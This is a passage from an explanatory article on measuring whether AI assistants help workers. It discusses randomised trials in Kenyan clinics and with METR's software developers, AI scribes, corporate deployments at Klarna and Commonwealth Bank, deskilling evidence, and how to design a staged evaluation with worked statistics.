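A panel of physicians rated 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the recorded diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Agweyu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of better care. But the panel only read the records, and clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into them, as in Penda's earlier study.

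The assistant made little difference to measures that depend less on wording. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics when clinicians had the assistant and 79% when they did not. Clinicians with the assistant were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these patient groups were small (315 patients had a fever), so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

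The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected all of the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. A measure of adoption that includes partial use would have counted those cases as successes. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that weren't in the record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

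One explanation for the main result is that the assistant has no effect on treatment failure. The interval includes an odds ratio of 1. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when many conditions seen in primary care clear up without treatment.

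Another possibility is that the effect was too small for the trial to detect. The researchers planned for a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and the interval makes a benefit that large unlikely. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Five fewer would be well worth having, since the model costs 4 US cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group's rate was 2%, as their plan assumed. The more important problem was planning for such a large effect. With the plan's other assumptions unchanged, a trial would need about 36,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

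The benefit may also have been lost because clinicians didn't always act on the advice. The review of red alerts and the lack of any added incentive to use the tool both fit this explanation. In Penda's earlier study, clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved after a coaching campaign. However, the review doesn't show that following more of the advice would have prevented failures. Penda could test this by giving all clinicians the assistant and randomly choosing which of them get coaching.

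A small benefit, reduced by incomplete follow-through, seems the most likely of these explanations, but the trial can't rule out that the assistant had no benefit. Several features of the trial would also have made the groups more alike. Clinicians with and without the assistant worked in the same buildings, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access. Some of the control group may have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, whose main period ended four days before the trial began.

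The trial's main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, may also be too short-term to show some important benefits. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US public broadcaster NPR, describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had missed it, the boy might well have had no treatment failure within two weeks. A single case can't show how often this happens.

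### METR's first trial with developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that randomised tasks rather than workers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and only then learned whether they could use AI on it. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can increase the amount of code or the number of submissions without increasing the amount of useful work done.

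The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (interval 2% to 39%). Before adjustment, the difference was 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis corrected for this. Unlike in the Kenyan trial, the adjustment changed the size of the result but not its direction.

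Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but had to write instructions, wait for the AI and review its output. They accepted less than 44% of what it generated. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which fits the joint-accuracy formula. However, the comparison comes from a small part of the data, and Becker and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

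Some of the AI's shortcomings would not show up on a benchmark that checks only whether code works. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone on several of the same projects often got the core function right but left out documentation or tests. A developer would still have to add these before the project accepted the work.

An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Both results can be correct because the trials used different tools and different people. A task set by researchers also gives developers less chance to use years of knowledge about their own project.

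### Perceived and measured savings

Developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial measured a slowdown, so this later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. Economists and machine learning researchers did no better, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to imagine doing the same task without it. The trial avoided this problem even though the developers recorded their own times, because they only had to report how long they had just worked.

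In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI leads people to take on tasks they would never have done by hand, a problem that the Copilot pilot's evaluation corrected for.

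METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Subtracting 40 points to correct the survey would be a mistake, since both the models and people's experience with them had changed. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Doctors' note-taking offers another comparison, because record systems log how long each note takes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two AI scribes, which record the conversation with the patient and draft the note. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 238 physicians used one of the scribes or neither. According to the trade magazine 24x7, physicians with the scribe Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note than before the trial, but the control group also became 18 seconds faster. A pilot without a control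 group would have shown a saving of 41 seconds instead of about 23. HealthDay reports that, after adjustment, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial's surveys covered burnout and mental workload, so they can't show whether physicians overestimated the time they saved. Two studies without random assignment addressed this more directly. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, while most users reported saving hours a week. Over five days, 13.6 minutes a day adds up to more than an hour, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. The logs also included only frequent users, while the survey included everyone and covered work outside clinic hours.

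*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared perceived and actual changes for 310 physicians. The vast majority thought they were spending less time on notes, but those who had spent the most time before saved the most. Regression to the mean may explain part of that pattern. Neither study found an error like that of the developers, who believed a tool had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

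### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
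| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include no change. The larger problem is that developers avoided the control condition. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

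One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts the time from 20 hours to 2 on two of them and from 2 hours to 1.9 on each of the other eight. AI then cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer submits only the other eight, a trial will measure a saving of 5%, which is correct for those tasks but a poor guide to the developer's work as a whole. Losing the most enthusiastic developers also lowers the measured saving if they are the ones who benefit most.

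Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none. Separately from the previous problem, this can bias the comparison even for the tasks in the trial. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish will be shorter on average, and AI will seem less helpful than it is.

METR (2026) therefore regards the estimates as probably a lower bound on the time saved. That is reasonable, but other problems could make the estimates too high. Some developers chose tasks that suited AI, so the time saved may overstate the gain on ordinary tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and then had trouble saying how long either had taken.

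A reanalysis modestly supports METR's view of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were mainly of that kind, leaving them out would lower the average speed-up. But the reanalysis includes only tasks that developers submitted, so it can't be used to measure how much larger the gain was on the withheld tasks.

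Each of METR's proposed redesigns solves only part of the problem. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to go without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would make developers more likely to refuse to take part and leave fewer units to compare. If researchers chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks may be unlike their normal work. METR also plans to make more use of questionnaires, records of ordinary AI use and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

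By July 2026, developers' preference for using AI had ruled out a trial to measure its effect, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). METR then tried a comparison in which everyone had AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

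This design gives participants much less reason to refuse, and it suits an organisation that already uses one assistant and is thinking of replacing it. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task in AI research is a narrow basis for predicting gains elsewhere.

An employer can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding who gets the assistant, as Alibaba did. Workers in the control group may still quietly refuse their assignment by using a chatbot on their own phones. The trial would then compare the company's assistant with whatever tools those workers had found for themselves.

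### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment removes the need to guess what would have happened without the assistant, which the developers in METR's trial guessed wrongly. It also separates the effect of an AI scribe from note-taking getting faster in general. But it can't make up for a lack of data on rare events. The Kenyan trial recorded 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the assistant and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the assistant could have prevented more than half of these events or nearly doubled them. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes.

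Trials that use more frequent measures, such as ratings of notes, need far fewer patients. These measures are useful only if they are linked to the rare outcome, and the Kenyan trial found a clear improvement in the ratings but not in treatment failure.

Trials that assign tasks can also miss extra work for colleagues. METR counted the time developers spent on a task, including changes they made after review, but not the reviewer's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the gain in finished software was smaller. Because the firms chose when to adopt, this is weaker causal evidence than a randomised trial, but a trial that timed only the developers who wrote the code could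 not have measured the added review time.

The assistant may change while a trial is running. Agweyu and colleagues specify one release of GPT-4o, so their result applies to a known system, though that release was already old when the paper came out in 2026. METR's developers could use any tool they liked, so the 19% slowdown is an average over several models. An upgrade halfway through doesn't bias the comparison if tasks with and without AI are spread evenly over time. But METR's developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. Anyone who left the AI-allowed tasks until a better model arrived would have made AI look more helpful than it was for most of the trial. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the order affected their result.

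## What is observed after launch

Once every worker has the assistant, the organisation usually has no control group. But it sees many more cases over a much longer period than a trial covers, and some failures show up only after launch.

The simplest failures to emerge after launch are rare errors, which a short pilot can easily miss. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, once invented a refund policy for a customer (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions but had to pay back $880. Other failures depend on the time of year. A shop that runs its pilot in May will have no Christmas returns, just as the study at the Nigerian clinics had few malaria cases because it took place in the dry season.

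The supplier may also replace the assistant's model, and the pilot's results then describe a product that the organisation no longer uses. In *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), Shashank Verma, an engineering leader at Australia's Commonwealth Bank, says that bought-in platforms "can't be black boxes" when they run millions of customer interactions. An organisation can rerun its stored cases on each new version to find changes in the answers, but this won't show whether workers are checking those answers as carefully as before.

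Customers adapt too. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they actively tried to get round chatbots. Of these, 43.9% said they shouted "human" or "person" at automated phone systems. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll, and a single poll can't show whether the habit is spreading. If the habit is spreading, it could mislead systems like Alibaba's, which escalate a chat when they detect frustration. A customer who swears only to reach a person would look like a failure of the AI agent. A four-week pilot could miss this habit, because someone who contacts a company twice a year is unlikely to pick it up in that time.

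### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist when necessary. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and in August it reversed the decision. It told the technology news site Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the employees.

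The only figure the bank offered to support the cuts was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the workers, said the bank had not provided evidence for this. Its members reported that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, says the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

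Both claims could be true, since the bot could have removed 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons. Tarre puts the contact centre's load at about 50,000 phone calls a day, so 2,000 a week would be less than 1% of the total, and normal weekly variation could hide a change that small. To measure the saving, the bank could have randomly assigned callers to the bot or the old system and compared how much of the workers' time each group needed.

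The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, attributes the extra calls to the bot. Callers who get no help may ring again, but the bank did not say in its statement that this had happened. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, an announcement to members, reports instead that management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would continue for several months. If that is right, the bank's mistake was in forecasting demand. A short randomised pilot could have shown how much work the bot saved per call, but not how many customers would call over the following months. The bank would have needed to watch call volumes for longer before cutting jobs.

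### Klarna's return to human staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant, which talks directly to customers, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, with an average resolution time of under two minutes. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

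The change was smaller than many headlines implied. Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance workers under the new arrangement, was still not replacing employees who left, and described itself as "very much still AI-first". According to Customer Experience Dive, the AI still handled two-thirds of enquiries, response times had improved by 82% since launch, and repeat issues had fallen by 25%.

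Klarna's published measures had improved while its chief executive was complaining about quality, but these reports give no figure for quality. The fall in repeat issues is relative to the period before launch, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed, and some customers may have given up. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly passed difficult questions to human staff. Such a chatbot could score well on speed without helping customers much with difficult problems.

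Klarna could have detected lower quality in a pilot by randomly assigning similar customers to the AI or to a worker and asking reviewers to judge both sets of conversations. But if Klarna had judged the pilot mainly on cost, as Siemiatkowski's remark suggests it might have, the AI would probably have passed anyway.

### Skill after routine use

Some of the most direct evidence that workers may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795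 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89). But colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. If doctors tended to use the software on patients more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the others. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations.

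A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among endoscopists after they stopped using AI software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

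| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement with the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill might therefore fade after doctors stop using the software. Neither study measured the same doctors both during the period of AI use and after it ended, so this remains a guess.

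The Norwegian result is weak evidence that the less experienced group lost no skill. Three of its seven members performed only 56 colonoscopies together in the last phase, and all three had found fewer polyps than average at the start. If every endoscopist had kept their original detection rate, this change in who performed the colonoscopies would alone have raised the group's rate to about 35.8%. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences are associated with finding more polyps, and the published odds ratio appears not to adjust for them. These endoscopists were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

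For the experienced group, the interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths. But the software had not improved this group's detection. These doctors may have paid little attention to it, in which case using it would have done little to erode their skill.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether people learn from work that they can do only with AI. They studied 573 Boston Consulting Group employees in spring 2024. A randomly chosen group received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a short training session in using it. The control group learned to use search engines and programming websites instead. Each consultant was assigned two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Of the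 573 participants, 487 finished both tasks.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Everyone then answered five technical questions and was told not to use ChatGPT. Those who had worked with it earlier did no better than the control group. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, concludes that "little to no knowledge is retained". The newer version says only that there is no evidence of a difference between the groups. This is more accurate because the control group had also practised the tasks, so both groups may have learned something. Five questions, one of them about tossing a coin three times, would miss much of what they might have learned.

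This experiment is about failing to gain a skill, not losing one, and it covers only a few hours of practice. In the technical support study, workers who had used an assistant for several months stayed faster during outages. This difference may be because they had practiced longer or because they were doing their usual job.

An organisation can also lose skill when experienced people leave. According to The American Bazaar, Ford found that its automated quality checks did not incorporate the knowledge of veteran staff, and it brought back and promoted over 350 experienced engineers. A pilot would probably not reveal this loss if the veterans were still there correcting the system's mistakes.

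### Override rates

The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became too confident in it. Wiles and colleagues asked all participants how likely GPT-4 was to answer certain questions correctly. On the four it couldn't answer, those who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. Workers whose trust grows faster than the assistant improves may check its work less, which makes one of the most common monitoring measures hard to interpret.

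An override is a worker's decision to reject a suggestion or replace its substance. The table shows two possible situations six months after the launch of an invented assistant that makes 1,000 suggestions a month.

| | At launch | Later, with better advice | Later, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Wrong suggestions | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 80 | 90 | 80 |
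| Wrong suggestions overridden | 120 | 60 | 70 |
| Override rate | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong suggestions adopted | 80 | 40 | 130 |

In both situations the override rate falls from 20% to 15%, and adoption rises from 80% to 85%. But the number of wrong suggestions that workers adopt falls by half in one and rises by more than half in the other.

Human review can distinguish better advice from less checking by workers. Among 200 randomly chosen suggestions that workers adopted, reviewers should find about 9 wrong ones if the advice has improved and about 31 if workers are checking less. Mixing in some suggestions that workers overrode, without labeling either kind, stops reviewers from assuming that a colleague has already approved what they are reading. The sample has to be random because reviewing only complaints or escalations would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

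Overrides may also fall because the month's cases were easier. Random review would then find fewer errors too, even though the assistant was no better. Rerunning a fixed set of stored cases would show whether its answers had improved.

### Repeat contacts, complaints and automated graders

Measures of whether a customer's problem was solved can be just as ambiguous. Commonwealth Bank says it resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations entirely within the messaging channel in May 2026. Tarre's article does not explain how the bank decides that a conversation is resolved. Suppose 85 of every 100 conversations end without a transfer, but 10 of those customers then phone about the same problem. At most 75% of the conversations would have solved the customer's problem, and the bank would need to link its messaging and phone records to find this out.

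Even a linked record misses customers who solve the problem elsewhere. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes a woman whose smart lock failed and locked her family out. The helpline's AI offered no way to reach a person, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith. She had no reason to call back, so a measure based on repeat contacts could count the call as a success.

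Her complaint exposed the failure, but complaint totals are a poor measure of how common such failures are. The China Consumers Association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and other AI tools in the first half of 2026, but the article gives no separate count of these complaints. Complaints of all kinds fell by about 1%, to 985,928. A rise in complaints about AI could mean that the service got worse, that more companies were using AI, or that people had become more willing to complain about it.

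Automated graders can score every conversation, but they make mistakes of their own. Let e be the true share of wrong replies, s the share of wrong replies that the grader flags, and f the share of right replies that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. If 4% of replies are wrong, the grader flags 8.4% of them all. If errors double to 8%, it flags 11.8%, so the dashboard shows an increase of only two-fifths. People can estimate s and f by checking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, and the organisation can then correct the figure:

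e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The correction works only while s and f stay the same. If a model update changes the style of the replies and f rises from 5% to 8.5%, the grader will again flag about 11.8%, even though the assistant makes no more errors than before. Wiles and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to grade written answers and had a data scientist validate the grading. One check can be enough for an experiment with fixed tasks, but in live use people have to repeat it as the model and the cases change.

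### Which failures become public

Outsiders see only a small, uneven selection of this evidence. Commonwealth Bank's reversal became news after the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. A company without an organised workforce might have corrected the same mistake quietly, or never noticed it. Companies also choose which measures to publish and how to define them. Even Alibaba's two experiments used different periods for counting repeat contacts (three days and seven days), so comparing such figures between companies is even riskier.

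Surveys cover more employers but give little detail. The American Bazaar cites research by Orgvue, a workforce planning firm, in which 39% of business leaders had laid off employees because of AI, and 55% of those leaders later concluded that this had been a mistake. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers who had eliminated a position mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar role. Both firms sell services to employers making such decisions. Their figures also don't show whether the AI gave bad answers, customers disliked it, or managers had misjudged how much work would remain. An employer can also regret the job cuts but keep using AI. Less than a year after apologising to the 45 workers, Commonwealth Bank had a new AI platform handling more than two million customer conversations a month.

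## Planning an evaluation from first tests to full use

An invented support centre can show how the tests fit together. Its 200 workers work in ten teams of 20 and take chats from one shared queue. Each worker handles about 100 chats a week, so the centre handles about 4,000 a day. Within a week, 20% of customers return with the same problem. The centre is considering an assistant that drafts a reply to each customer message, which the worker can send, edit or ignore. A serious failure here means a message that reveals another customer's data or wrongly costs a customer money.

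| Stage | Question | Measure | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (2 weeks) | Are the drafts worth a worker's time? | Grades for drafts on 1,000 stored chats; 20 workers' replies to prepared chats, some with planted errors | At least 85% of drafts are right, and workers reply better with them than without | Even perfect use of the drafts would not cover the cost |
| Silent trial (2 weeks) | Does the assistant work on current chats? | Delay for every draft; grades for 400 random drafts | 95% arrive within five seconds, and accuracy is within 3 points of the offline result | Drafts draw on the wrong customer's record, and engineers can't fix it |
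| Small pilot (4 weeks, 30 workers) | How do workers use it, and what goes wrong? | Adoption, interviews, review of 100 random chats per worker | Reviewers find no serious failure, and checking takes less time than the drafts save | A serious failure recurs after a repair |
| Randomised rollout (4 weeks) | Does it improve the service? | Repeat contacts and time per chat, against a control group | The 95% interval excludes a rise in repeat contacts of more than 2 points, and the time saved covers the cost | The whole interval shows a rise in repeat contacts |
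| Monitoring | Does it keep working? | Monthly review of random chats; stored cases rerun after each update | Errors stay within the limit set at launch | Errors exceed the limit, and the previous version does no better |

The thresholds are only examples, so the centre should set its own before each stage begins. If a result meets neither condition, the centre fixes the fault and repeats the stage.

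The stored chats should be more recent than any used to tune the assistant, and no customer should appear in both sets. *TRIAGE*, a framework for testing diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), covers the same precautions for patients' data.

Whether an assistant meets an accuracy threshold also depends on who grades its answers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers customers' questions about a referral programme at the technology company T-Tech. Four language models checked the same answers for unsupported claims and broken rules. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the answers and GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 1.7% and Kimi K3 flagged 1.5%. Under a 5% error limit, the agent would have failed with the first two judges and passed with the other two. All four found fewer errors in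 its answers than in those of an alternative version. The invented centre could therefore use an automatic judge to compare versions, but should have people grade a sample before applying its 85% threshold.

For the pilot, the centre picks three workers at random from the volunteers in each team. Since volunteers can bias the results, the centre uses the pilot to find faults and measures benefits during the rollout. The 30 pilot workers then keep the assistant, but the centre leaves them out of the comparison. Of the other 170 workers, 85 chosen at random get access and the rest wait four weeks.

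Before starting the rollout, the centre should check that it could meet its own condition. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome, which for a 20% rate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and let ρ be the within-worker correlation, the share of that variance that comes from lasting differences between workers. With k workers in each group and m chats per worker, the 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by about

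1.96 × √( 2 × [ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)] )

With ρ = 0.05, k = 85 and m = 400, this is 2.8 percentage points. Even if the groups had identical results, the interval would include a rise of more than 2 points, so the assistant would fail. The centre can avoid this by subtracting each worker's repeat-contact rate in the previous month. If the differences between workers are stable, the first term disappears and the second doubles, which narrows the interval to about 0.8 points either side. Real differences are only partly stable, so the true figure would be between the two.

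The centre should also fix the end date in advance. Managers who check the results daily and stop at the first significant difference will often mistake chance for a real effect. Before the four weeks are up, they should act only on signs of harm.

### What to randomise

The centre could assign the assistant to chats, workers, teams, sites or time periods. The main difficulties are that workers learn from one another and that customers share a queue.

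| Unit | Effect of learning | Effect of the shared queue | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Workers reuse good drafts in their control chats | Time saved or lost in one chat affects the worker's other chats | Comparing two versions of the drafts |
| Worker | Colleagues copy one another's replies | Both groups' customers wait equally long | Measuring quality and time per chat |
| Team | Less copying between groups | Same as for workers | Teams whose members constantly share replies |
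| Site | Very little copying | No problem if each site has its own queue | Organisations with many sites |
| Time period | Workers remember what they learned when the assistant was on | The whole queue changes together, but backlogs carry over | Measuring waiting times |

Suppose customers wait five minutes on average, and giving the assistant to half the workers cuts this to three. Each customer goes to whichever worker is free, so customers served by workers without the assistant also wait three minutes on average. Comparing the two groups of workers therefore shows no effect on waiting, although the average wait fell by two minutes.

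The measured difference between the groups is usually too small as well when control workers learn from colleagues who have the assistant. If the assistant raises the share of solved problems by 4 points and control workers pick up a quarter of that gain, the trial will show 3 points. This underestimate makes a measured benefit more convincing, but it can also hide harm. If one of the assistant's drafts misstates the returns policy and the mistake spreads through the team chat, repeat contacts will rise in both groups. The comparison can also be biased in the assistant's favour, for example if workers with access pass their hardest customers to colleagues without it.

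If the centre assigned the assistant by team, one unusually good leader among its ten teams could noticeably change the result. With assignment by site, the centre couldn't separate the assistant's effect from any other difference between the sites, because there are only two. It therefore assigns the assistant by individual worker, although this means its main comparison won't measure waiting times.

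In a stepped rollout, teams get the assistant in a random order until all have it. Two teams could start every fortnight, with the last two starting after eight weeks. This design is useful when the centre can train only a few workers at a time, or when staff would object if some of them never got the assistant. The analysis should compare teams in the same week, using only teams that haven't started yet as controls. Early teams may still be improving with practice, and subtracting that improvement from later teams' results would understate how much the assistant helps them.

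Alternating periods suit effects that appear and fade quickly. The centre could turn the assistant on for everyone on randomly chosen days and compare waiting times with those on the other days, leaving out the first hour of each day to reduce the effect of the previous day's backlog. It would count a repeat contact under the day of the customer's first chat. This design is poor at measuring learning, because workers still remember good replies on days when the assistant is off.

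### Serious failures too rare to see

Suppose the pilot's reviewers read 3,000 chats and find no serious failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p and chats are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a pilot of 3,000 chats has no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 0.1%. A service with a million chats a day could therefore still have up to 1,000 serious failures a day, and the invented centre could have up to four.

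Chats by the same worker are not independent, however. A careless worker may miss many bad drafts, while a careful one misses none. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 reviewed chats for each of 30 workers and a within-worker correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 3,000 chats therefore give about as much information as 504 independent ones (3,000 ÷ 5.95), and the bound rises to about 0.6%, or 24 serious failures a day at the centre.

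Reading more chats from the same workers adds little information. If reviewers read all 400 chats that each worker handles in the four weeks, the effective sample rises only from 504 to 573 and the bound falls to 0.52%. Reading 100 chats from each of 120 workers, the same total, gives an effective sample of about 2,017 and a bound of 0.15%. To learn about rare failures, the centre should therefore include more workers before it collects chats for more weeks.

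These bounds are approximate. A pilot without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster by worker, so the centre has to use the correlation measured for a more common error. Failures may also cluster by cause, such as an outdated refund rule that affects every chat about one product. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure they read, and the bound doubles if they notice only half.

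Before launch, T-Tech decided that critical errors must occur in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments that people reviewed. Stoianov and colleagues report a rate of 0.7% in 722 segments, with an interval of 0.3% to 1.6%, so the AI agent passed easily. But at 4,000 chats a day, 0.7% would be 28 critical errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much such an error harms the customer. A lower limit would have required a larger review.

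### Offline tests followed by live comparison

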